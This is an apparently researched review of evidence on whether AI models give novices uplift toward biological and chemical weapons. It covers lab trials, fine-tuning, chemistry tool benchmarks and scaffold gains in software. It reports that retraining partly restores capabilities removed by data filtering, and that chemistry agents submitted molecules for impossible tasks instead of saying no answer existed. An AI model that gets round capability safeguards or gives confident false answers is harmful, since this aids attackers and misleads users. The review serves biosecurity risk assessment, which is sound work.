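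They also found that training first on general biology text made the later stages more effective. Wallace and colleagues skipped this step, so their results for gpt-oss may understate what a group willing to take more time could achieve. However, the models in this study had at most about four billion parameters, and a much larger model already trained on a lot of biology text might benefit less.

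*An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in two models trained for computational biology. Both improved in their own field but did poorly outside it. One answered general "how-to" questions well but did poorly on questions about specific settings, which are often the details a person following instructions most needs to get right.

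Retraining has also at least partly restored abilities that developers or researchers had withheld from biological design models by filtering the training data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) found this in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, as did Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*.

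## Whether AI assistance carries over to work at the laboratory bench

A model's score on a biology test matters for weapons risk only if people can turn its answers into results. Three trials published in 2025 and 2026 gave models to people with little or no laboratory experience and compared their performance with that of people who had only the internet. Participants worked entirely on a computer in one trial and did physical experiments in the other two.

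### Novices with models on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based ("in silico") biology tasks relevant to biosecurity. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with language models and without them. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, either with models or without, and the longest task allowed up to 13 hours. Participants with models could choose among several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

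The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

Dividing 17 by 5 gives only 3.4. The 4.16 figure appears to be an odds ratio, since Zhang and colleagues label its interval that way, and multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%.

The gain varied greatly between tests:

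| Test | Internet only | With models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% |
| Designing DNA fragments (from ABC-Bench) | 17% | 78% |
| Long-form virology design | 58% | 53% |

The long-form virology task was the only one of the eight sets on which models didn't help, and the only one for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that this changed the task from finding the right source to reading it. If so, some of the models' advantage on other tests came from finding information, which is what a search tool does. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for human participants and some models refused to answer.

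Models working alone often did better than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, the models alone scored 49% and novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But a few participants found questions from that exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped using it early.

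A novice can score below the model by rejecting a correct answer or choosing the wrong one when models disagree. About 83% of participants with model access tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. That makes sense for questions the models usually get right, but following a wrong answer in a laboratory can waste days of work.

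Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 28% against the experts' 22%. The experts couldn't use models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison doesn't show that the novices were as capable as virologists. The results on six of the eight test sets come from just ten novices, although each answered many questions.

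### Eight weeks in a laboratory

By early 2025, o3 had outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. As METR (2026) recounts, it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran a trial that summer to find out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results.

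Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. After everyone had four hours of training in using models, the organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

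The participants had five tasks. The first was to measure small amounts of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to join pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and to produce a harmless virus that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Together, these three tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The last task was to measure a quantity of RNA.

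Staff gave participants a goal for each task but no instructions. Participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample. The models ran without the automated filters that developers use to block dangerous requests, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the results.

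| Task | Internet only | With models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Measuring liquids | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% (5 people) | 5.2% (4 people) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. This comparison could be biased because it leaves people out after random assignment, although 64 people remained in each group. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

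Hong and colleagues then divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group did better on 21. (Active Site's shorter summary counts 17 steps, with the model group ahead on 16.) Anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the step results are not independent, and an early lead can persist through the rest of the task. Under a statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI models helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

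The trial doesn't settle whether the benefits of good advice compound at the bench, as the benefits of quick tests can in software. If they did, the model group's lead should have grown as each task went on. In cell culture, the lead grew from 11 percentage points at an intermediate milestone to 14 at completion. In cloning, the model group led by five points at the milestone but trailed by three at the end. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

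### What the results rule out

Because so few people finished the hardest tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI models multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If the assumptions of their statistical model are right, there is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval).

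The interval makes a threefold improvement unlikely, but models could still double the chance of success, leave it unchanged or reduce it by a quarter. Hong and colleagues put the probability of at least some benefit at 85.5%. This result is less reliable than one from a planned analysis, because they chose the method after seeing how few people had succeeded and used only five tasks to estimate the effect on tasks in general.

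Even the smaller multiple from the computer trial, about 3.4, is above this range. The tasks and participants differed, but the contrast suggests that AI can help much less at the bench than on written questions.

Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The results contradict this forecast on one measure but not on another. The predicted gap of 15 percentage points falls outside the 95% interval for the actual gap, which runs from 10 points in favour of the internet group to 7 points in favour of the model group. But the forecast also implied that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is just inside the combined analysis's interval of 0.69 to 2.35 for the core tasks.

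Completing all three core tasks is a weak measure because only nine of the 153 participants managed it. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have led six to five. If models really doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A standard calculation suggests a trial would need about 435 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 10%.

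The result also depends heavily on a few capable individuals. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. If success at virus production had otherwise been unrelated to success at cloning, about 2% of the internet group and 3% of the model group would have completed all three core tasks. The actual rates were 6.6% and 5.2%, so the same people tended to succeed at both. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse, people who scored higher on a test of non-verbal reasoning succeeded more often. Random assignment balances such differences on average, but two groups of this size can still contain unequal numbers of unusually able people.

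### How participants used models, images and video

People in the model group sent an average of 23 prompts a day. About 60% uploaded at least one image, for instance to ask about something they could see in the laboratory. The 60% figure leaves out images sent to Claude, because its records didn't include uploaded files.

Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging whether cells look healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

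The internet group could already watch people do laboratory work, so the trial measured what models add to video as well as to written sources. Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, argued that information and communications technology had already made tacit knowledge somewhat less of a barrier. If so, a small gain from models could be partly because the internet had already supplied some of the help. More than half of the internet group learned without a teacher to keep human cells alive, although Hong and colleagues had expected beginners to find this hard.

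Some participants hardly used the models, while others generated up to 1.4 million tokens. Neither the amount of use nor the number of uploaded images predicted success at cell culture. Participants chose how much to use the models, so this doesn't show that more use wouldn't help. Those who struggled may have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit from the answers.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants in the model group also became less confident that the models were useful, while those in the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them. The two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the tasks probably weren't harder for one group than for the other.

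Cloning shows most clearly why these results were disappointing. The models often produced incorrect DNA sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. The model group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but was no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, said in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (Hindustan Times) that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

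### A ten-person pilot at Los Alamos

The biology exercise run by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory was much smaller. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the others had only the internet. The organisers encouraged the first group to use ChatGPT's deep research feature.

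On the first attempt, three of the five people with the model and one of the five without it completed all three days. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 26% of the time. Five of the six failures came on the second day, when participants had to grow the bacteria to the right stage. Everyone who completed the second day also completed the third.

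After a second attempt, four people in the model group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet group's total as three, but its description of the attempts implies two, so the gap was either one person or two.

Experts also helped anyone who was stuck, sometimes by suggesting how to write another prompt. This help kept people working long enough for the researchers to observe every stage, but it also made the success rates a poor measure of what novices could do alone. It may also have narrowed the gap between the groups, because the experts could give the internet group help it would otherwise have lacked.

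The researchers' observations are the more useful part of the pilot. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could also handle video and audio, but they found the interface distracting and mostly went back to text. That version's instructions also repeatedly included pressing a red button on machines that had none. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 with deep research, although participants then complained that long answers slowed them down.

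A manual for the actual machine would have corrected the mistake about the button, so a tool that retrieves manuals might have helped. But the switch changed both the model and the way people used it, so the improvement can't be credited to deep research alone.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing future trials into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before. Someone who failed at cell culture could then receive healthy cells and go on to the next task. This would give researchers many more results from the later stages, where Active Site had very few.

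### Whether skill or advice held the novices back

The gains may have been small because the models gave good advice but the novices lacked the tacit knowledge to carry it out. This fits Olvera's view that people learn such skills from hands-on mentors. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that producing a virus involves much more than putting genetic material into cells.

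Active Site's original figures for cloning seemed to support this view. In the model group, 60 people requested materials, and the researchers recorded 56 as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. It looked as though most people knew which materials to use but couldn't do the lab work.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), SecureBio and the RAND Corporation re-examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. Many of the 56 participants had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct, and the notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones. Based on each person's last attempt, 27 used the wrong pieces and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked.

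| What happened in cloning | People in the model group |
|---|---:|
| Never requested materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong DNA or the wrong method | 31 |
| Had a workable plan but did not succeed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Among people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with the 12 of 56 (21%) implied by the original figures. The reanalysis therefore makes the physical work look easier and the planning look much harder. Choosing the DNA takes no laboratory skill, since the information needed is in the sequences themselves. Rodriguez and colleagues picked this stage because they expected that models could give the right advice if people supplied enough context.

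They conclude that the models' mistakes may account for part of the low uplift. They also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written prompts much better than the mid-2025 models did. They expect future trials with newer models to find more uplift, but better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work.

In the reanalysis, 17 of the 29 people with workable plans still didn't succeed, so a lack of tacit knowledge could still explain many of the failures. The group's 41% success rate may also be too high for novices in general, because people who chose the right DNA may have been more careful or more able in other ways. Rodriguez and colleagues describe the rate as an upper bound because they can't tell how the other participants would have done with a workable plan.

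Cloning was also hard for people who got no advice from models. In the internet group, 18% succeeded, about the same share as in the model group. Wrong answers can explain why the models didn't improve on that rate, but not why it was so low.

Someone with the right materials might still fail at the bench because they followed bad advice about a later step or ran out of time, so failure doesn't prove that they lacked tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* draws attention to the many small decisions and fixes that papers leave out of their methods sections. A colleague could explain many of these, and perhaps a model could too. Brent and McKelvey's argument that a model can describe much of what people call tacit knowledge applies best to these details, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument applies best to skills that even experts can't describe.

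The differences between tasks do not fit well with a simple version of the tacit knowledge explanation. If physical skill had been the main limit on what models could add, they would probably have helped more with cloning, which includes a stage that people can do entirely on a computer, than with cell culture, which depends on sterile handling and recognising healthy cells. Instead, cell culture showed the largest gain from models in percentage points, and the model group did slightly worse than the internet group at cloning. However, participants chose which tasks to attempt and when, so comparisons between tasks are less reliable than comparisons between groups.

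The novices may also have gotten less help from the models than they could have. In the computer trial, people using models of about the same generation scored 78% on designing DNA fragments, while in the laboratory trial only 33 of the 60 people who requested materials (55%) ended up using the right fragments. The tasks differed, but the people in the computer trial could program and may have been better at giving a model the files and details it needed. This fits the finding that the models performed badly when given poor prompts. A wrong answer in the records could therefore reflect the model's limited ability, missing information from the user, or both.

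Neither laboratory trial covered everything a real attempt would involve. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks and didn't ask participants to combine them into one project. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show that a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a full project alone. The obstacles left out of the trials could make good advice less effective, or give a model more problems to help with.

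### What each explanation predicts for better tools

If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, search and software that produce better text should add little. More novices might have a workable plan, but the share of those with a plan who succeed should stay near 41%. Tools that demonstrate a technique, watch the user or do the work would be more useful. Hong and colleagues mention augmented reality, which could overlay instructions on what a person sees, and tools that automate laboratory work.

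If wrong advice is the main barrier, tools could help much more. Software can check whether pieces of DNA fit together before anyone touches a sample. If such a tool had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and they had succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have made the correct DNA instead of 12. That would have raised the success rate for the whole group from 16% to 32%. This estimate is optimistic, because the people whose plans the tool corrected might be less skilled at the bench, but it shows how software could improve physical results.

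That possibility weakens the contrast with software work. Choosing DNA pieces is part of a laboratory project, but it is done on a computer and can be checked quickly and fairly reliably.

Newer models complicate the prediction. If a 2026 model usually chooses the right DNA without tools, a program that checks its choice will rarely change the result. Uplift compared with internet access alone would rise because the model had improved, but the tool would add less to it. A trial that found more uplift with newer models would therefore not show that tools had become more valuable.

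If poor use of the models is the main barrier, the most valuable addition might be something simple, such as software that asks the user for missing details before it answers. A novice with that software should score closer to the model working alone. The gap between 25% and 49% on the molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' trial suggests how much novices' scores might improve. A tool that added more information without improving the user's questions would help less.

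None of the three trials separated the effect of tools from the effect of the models. Zhang and colleagues gave their model group access to Gemini Deep Research, limited to one request an hour, and the Los Alamos group had ChatGPT's equivalent. Neither trial had a group using the same models without those features. Active Site let participants use its chosen models however they liked. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of what would happen with additional scaffolds and tools.

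A trial of tools could measure people's plans without waiting for them to complete a whole project. Researchers could give everyone the same model, add a DNA-checking program for half of them and count how many used a workable plan. In Active Site's model group, 29 of 77 people (38%) did. If the program raised that to 60%, a trial with about 78 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Active Site's trial was almost the same size. Researchers could then follow the same people to the bench to see how many of the extra workable plans led to correct DNA.

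## How chemical weapons differ and how little has been measured

All three trials involved biology, and nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial in chemistry. Claims about AI and chemical weapons are therefore often based on results from biology, even though the practical obstacles differ.

### Quantity, materials, danger and old knowledge

Living organisms reproduce, so a baker can grow a spoonful of yeast into a kilogram. Because chemicals don't reproduce, someone making a chemical weapon has to produce the whole quantity, and making more takes more raw material. Even in ordinary chemistry, a reaction that works in a small flask may behave differently in a large vessel.

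Some of the raw materials are hard to get. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, requires governments to declare certain activities involving listed chemicals. The list includes some precursors, the ingredients used to make an agent. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the treaty and inspects declared sites.

A failed attempt to make a toxic chemical may also injure the maker and use up material that is difficult to replace. Dangerous pathogens can infect the people who handle them too, but the biology trials used harmless substitutes, so participants could fail repeatedly and try again. Advice that prevents mistakes would therefore be more useful in chemical work than it was in those trials, and a confident wrong answer would do more harm.

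Much of the basic knowledge about chemical weapons is old. Armies used sulfur mustard in both World Wars, and C&EN's *The OPCW's never-ending fight to eliminate chemical weapons* reports that chemical weapons injured more than 1.3 million people in the First World War. A model has less to add if someone can already find the general science with a search engine, but old publications may not include the practical know-how.

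These differences don't show that AI would help less with chemical weapons than with biological ones. The developers of Apertus, a medium-sized open-weight model, left biological weapons out of their tests because someone working at home would lack the specialised equipment. They were more concerned about weapons that such a person might be able to make (*Apertus 1.5*, 2026).

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, shows how much practical obstacles can matter. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, its members released the nerve agent sarin on three Tokyo commuter lines in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult had university-trained chemists, a lot of money and its own buildings, but the plant it built for large-scale production never reached the planned output, and accidents there harmed cult members.

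This case supports both worry and doubt about the danger of AI. The cult's chemists already had training and access to published science, so a model that supplied only those things would have added little. A model that could diagnose production faults might have helped them more. The cult also killed 13 people despite its failures, so an attacker can do serious harm without overcoming every obstacle. But the attack happened long before modern AI, and a single case can't show how much difference a model would have made.

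### What tools add in ordinary chemistry

Researchers have been connecting language models to chemistry software for several years. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Crucible*, describe two early systems. ChemCrow gave GPT-4 access to 18 tools for tasks such as drug discovery and materials design. Coscientist, published in 2023, combined a language model with web search, programming and laboratory automation to plan and run experiments. *Can Agents Price a Reaction?* (2026) points out that these systems lacked a controlled benchmark. The systems showed that a model could use the tools, but provided little evidence of how much the tools improved its work across many tasks.

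Liu, Li and colleagues built such a benchmark from 18 published datasets in ordinary chemistry. Its 1,078 tasks include designing molecules, planning how to make them, calculating their properties and interpreting measurements. The researchers gave 14 models access to 75 chemistry tools, then ran every model again with all tools switched off. Each task has a maximum score of 1. Every model's average score at least doubled with tools, as these five examples show:

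| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Share of headroom closed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.3 (highest score) | 0.239 | 0.545 | 0.306 | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (largest gain) | 0.212 | 0.540 | 0.328 | 42% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.129 | 0.404 | 0.275 | 32% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.194 | 0.389 | 0.195 | 24% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning (lowest score) | 0.148 | 0.302 | 0.154 | 18% |

These gains are much larger than the one to four percentage points that browsing added on OpenAI's biology tests. Much of the difference is probably because many of the chemistry tasks need calculations that a language model can't do reliably by itself, just as biology models need code to handle long DNA sequences.

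Some of the gain also came from tasks that are nearly impossible without tools. In 70 of the tasks, the agent had to choose and run experiments from a set of recorded results or produce files from a simulation. Those tasks can account for only about 0.026 of GLM-5.3's gain of 0.306.

The five models with the highest scores without tools gained an average of 0.30 from using them, while the five with the lowest gained 0.22. This suggests that tools didn't mainly make up for missing knowledge, because then the models that knew least should have gained most. Stronger models may be better at choosing a tool and understanding its output. At least for tasks that involve calculation, a model's existing knowledge doesn't seem to make tools less useful.

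Even with tools, the agents did badly at planning how to make a molecule. The best score for finding a complete route was 0.31, although the graders accepted only the route in the original patent, so some workable answers were marked wrong. The agents were also poor at predicting reaction yields. The best model did no better than giving the same figure every time. When the actual yield was below 20%, only one of 140 predictions came within ten percentage points of it, and every model overestimated on average. Someone who relied on these predictions could waste a lot of material.

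The agents didn't always correct their mistakes after feedback from the software. In one case, a tool reported that a proposed molecule had the wrong formula, but the agent still ranked it first. Seven design tasks had requirements that no molecule could meet, and the right response was to say so. The agents submitted a molecule anyway in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks.

The agents scored highest on turning written procedures into structured instructions, which they could check in a simulator of laboratory robots. They never worked in a real laboratory, so the results measure gains in planning and calculation. They did not test whether the agents help with producing a larger quantity or handling a dangerous substance.

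### A trial of chemical attack planning

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, comes closest to measuring chemical uplift. In the chemical part of the study, 137 people who had taken some college chemistry but had no degree in it wrote attack plans. From the start, 45 used an unreleased Amazon model, while the other 92 used only a search engine. On a second day, 45 of the search-engine group revised their plans with the model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones had been produced with a model's help.

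The experts judged the model's scientific instruction to be at least expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases, compared with 19% of the biological ones. Yet the study found no technical uplift over the search engine in chemistry. The basic science is old, so the control group may have found equally good information online. The participants who had the model may also not have used its better answers.

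The operational, non-scientific parts of the revised plans did improve, by an amount close to the study's threshold for concern. But nobody revised a plan with the search engine alone, so the extra day of work could explain some or all of the improvement.

The researchers also set a strict standard for uplift. A gain had to cover at least 10% of the grading scale, remain statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, and appear both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. With groups of 45 and 92, the trial would probably have missed a technical benefit smaller than about half a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely scores vary).

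Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are expert opinions about what might work. The study measured what one model added to a search engine. It didn't compare that model with and without extra tools, or measure how much more useful the model could become after its release.

### What developers publish about chemical risk

Developers publish far less evidence about chemical weapons than about biological ones. Reflection AI assessed Beam's biological risk with four question sets, two agentic tasks, a refusal test and its 20-person trial. For chemical risk, it reports results only from the multiple-choice chemistry part of WMDP and mentions an outside evaluation without describing it. Beam answered 62.4% of the questions correctly, while the other models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%. Reflection AI concluded that Beam added little to the chemical risk from existing open-weight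 models.

The questions tested what the models knew without tools or written reasoning, because Reflection AI took the answer letter to which each model gave the highest probability. GLM-5.3 came first with 78.2%. In the ordinary chemistry tasks, it scored only 0.239 without tools and 0.545 with them. The two tests cover different material, but the contrast shows that a high score on a question set is weak evidence of what a model can do with chemistry software.

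Anthropic sets thresholds that cover chemical and biological weapons together, but its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has only part of a page on chemical risk and about ten pages on biological evaluations and results. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, mentions two experts who tested the model for chemical risk. For biology, it describes a trial in which average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using the model as an agent. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* reports that only three experts assessed chemical uplift for that later model.

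A combined verdict on chemical and biological risk is therefore based mainly on biology tests. A developer may have run more chemical tests and withheld the results because some could help an attacker, but outsiders can't tell whether any unpublished results support the verdict.

Evidence on fine-tuning is also limited. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of gpt-oss for chemistry, but work published in 2026 found that fine-tuning can raise an open model's performance on chemical weapons questions.

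### The OPCW's assessment

In March 2026, an expert group advising the OPCW published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on what AI means for the treaty. It says that the need for practical experience, including troubleshooting and scaling up, has historically limited the illicit production of highly toxic chemicals, as has access to precursors, specialised equipment and supply chains. AI can now make planning how to make a molecule faster and technically easier. The experts base this on what the software can do, not on trials that compare people with and without it.

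In a well-known study, researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted would be very toxic. Some resembled known chemical weapons. The study showed that AI can propose dangerous molecules, but a proposed molecule may be less toxic than predicted or very hard to make. Someone would still have to obtain the materials and produce enough of the chemical.

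Robotic cloud labs could weaken some of these physical limits. The experts cite a RAND paper that identified 15 organisations running such labs. In principle, a customer could design a molecule with AI and have a lab make it without handling any chemicals themselves. Authorities who watch only for suspicious purchases of chemicals and equipment might then miss part of the activity.

The experts note that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research. They suggest that companies offering AI tools for planning chemical synthesis verify their users and screen for prohibited chemicals. They also want the OPCW to follow the technology closely. No one has measured how much uplift AI agents and cloud labs together would give a novice.

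### Which claims rest on measurement

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that every frontier model in its comparison beat experts, who scored 43.3%, on a set of proxy questions about chemical weapons. It suggests that these models lower the barriers for attackers. That is an inference from the scores, because nobody has measured whether the models make it easier to produce a chemical weapon.

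| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Models can answer many questions related to chemical weapons | Measurement, on multiple-choice tests |
| Tools greatly improve models' work in ordinary chemistry | Measurement, on computer-based tasks |
| A model improves non-experts' chemical attack plans | One trial, which found no technical gain and an ambiguous operational one |
| A model without refusals adds nothing to what is on the web | Evaluators' judgement of selected answers from *Apertus 1.5* |
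| Tools increase uplift for chemical weapons | Analogy with ordinary chemistry |
| AI helps novices produce chemical agents | Analogy with biology trials and automated laboratories |
| Quantity and materials limit what AI can add | Reasoning from chemistry and past weapons programmes |

The analogy with ordinary chemistry suggests that tools could greatly improve planning and calculation, while the biology trials suggest that better answers may produce only small gains in hands-on lab work. Both could be true, since they concern different parts of the process.

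Researchers could safely test part of this in a teaching laboratory. Novices could make a small batch of a harmless compound such as aspirin, then try to make ten times as much. Some would use a model alone, and others would use the same model with chemistry tools. If the tools helped with the small batch but not the large one, that would support the view that quantity limits their value. If they helped with both, there would be less reason to expect only small gains in chemical weapons work.

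## How much agentic software tasks gain from the same additions

The claim that weapons work gains less from tools than software work does also needs evidence about software. If coding agents gained little from search, better scaffolds and further training, small gains in biology would not distinguish it from software.

### How a scaffold helps with software

Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a shopping website that charges some customers twice. Without a scaffold, the model can only suggest a change based on the code the developer pastes into the chat. With a scaffold, it can search the whole program, edit a file and run the tests. If a test fails, the scaffold returns the error message, which often identifies the faulty line, and the model can try again within seconds.

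A long job can produce more text than a model can handle at once, so many scaffolds also store notes and test results. Some divide the work, for instance by having one copy of the model write the fix and another check it. If the scaffold keeps earlier versions of the files, the model can undo a bad change, whereas contamination of a cell culture can't be undone.

### Early estimates of the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training. They covered tools, prompting, scaffolds, methods of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Because the original studies used different tests, they converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

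compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the computing power used to train the model, and C′ is the amount that would have produced the same performance without the addition. A gain of 5 means the addition helped as much as training with five times the computing power.

Most of the additions studied had gains above 5, many of them above 20. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, an agent scaffold had a gain of more than 10, although running it cost about 80 times as much as asking the model directly. Training a model to use a search engine, a calculator and a few other tools produced a gain of more than 20 on tests of factual knowledge.

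Many of these figures are minimums, so they don't show whether programming gained more than factual questions did. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. The models also date from 2023 or earlier, before developers routinely trained models to work as agents.

### Large gains on puzzles and security alerts

One of the largest recent gains was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that, at the maximum reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 98.6% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. With the second harness, Astra scored 99.9% at a different reasoning setting.

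The harnesses differed mainly in memory. The standard one kept only the notes Astra wrote, while the other preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condensed the history when it grew too long.

OpenAI had found a similar effect two months earlier with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

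These gains came from remembering feedback, since the games responded the same way under both harnesses. Better memory could also help with biology, where a project may last weeks and an assistant needs to recall why an earlier attempt failed. But the games always react identically to the same move and have a definite solution, and ARC Prize notes that they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

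The gain was even larger in a computer security study. In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) gave four smaller models an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour", along with summary counts of network events. No model identified the attack in any of its 100 runs. The researchers then had the same models follow a workflow of choosing database queries and keyword searches, summarising the results and giving a verdict. With this workflow, the models identified the attack in 81% to 100% of runs, with an average of 93%.

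The starting score of zero makes this gain look more impressive than it is. The paper's detailed results show that, without the workflow, three of the four models mostly answered "uncertain", which was sensible given how little evidence they had. The paper's text instead describes the models as calling the attack harmless. All the runs covered the same half-hour of a single attack. On a harmless half-hour from the same server, the workflow raised the average share of correct verdicts only from 44% to 56.5%, and GPT-5-mini answered "uncertain" every time.

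The workflow mainly gave the models evidence they had lacked, much as a single abstract did for O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, so it is a better test of retrieval than of retries. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 judged 98% of the alerts in one set correctly, and suggests that newer models may need progressively less scaffolding for such work.

### Coding agents under different scaffolds

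Studies of real programming mostly compare one scaffold with another. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test, agents fix real faults in open-source programs. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined the models that appear on the test's public leaderboard with at least two scaffolds. A typical model scored 15.6 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst. The typical spread between models that used the same scaffold was 12 points.

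Some of that difference is noise, because repeat entries of the same model and scaffold typically differed by 5.4 points. But a poorly suited scaffold can greatly lower a model's score. On a smaller version of the test, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a scaffold designed for software and 34% with a general-purpose one.

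METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found much less difference between METR's own simple scaffolds and the ones that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers. It tested whether the commercial scaffolds lengthen a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a basic loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. METR repeatedly resampled its results to estimate the uncertainty, and Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's other scaffold, Triframe, in only 14.5% of samples. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

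METR points out that commercial scaffolds are designed for a person to check in on the work, but its tests run without anyone doing so. These scaffolds might therefore help more in ordinary use than in METR's tests. Still, even on SWE-bench Verified, a very simple scaffold can come close to an elaborate one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code, and 77.6% with a far richer one.

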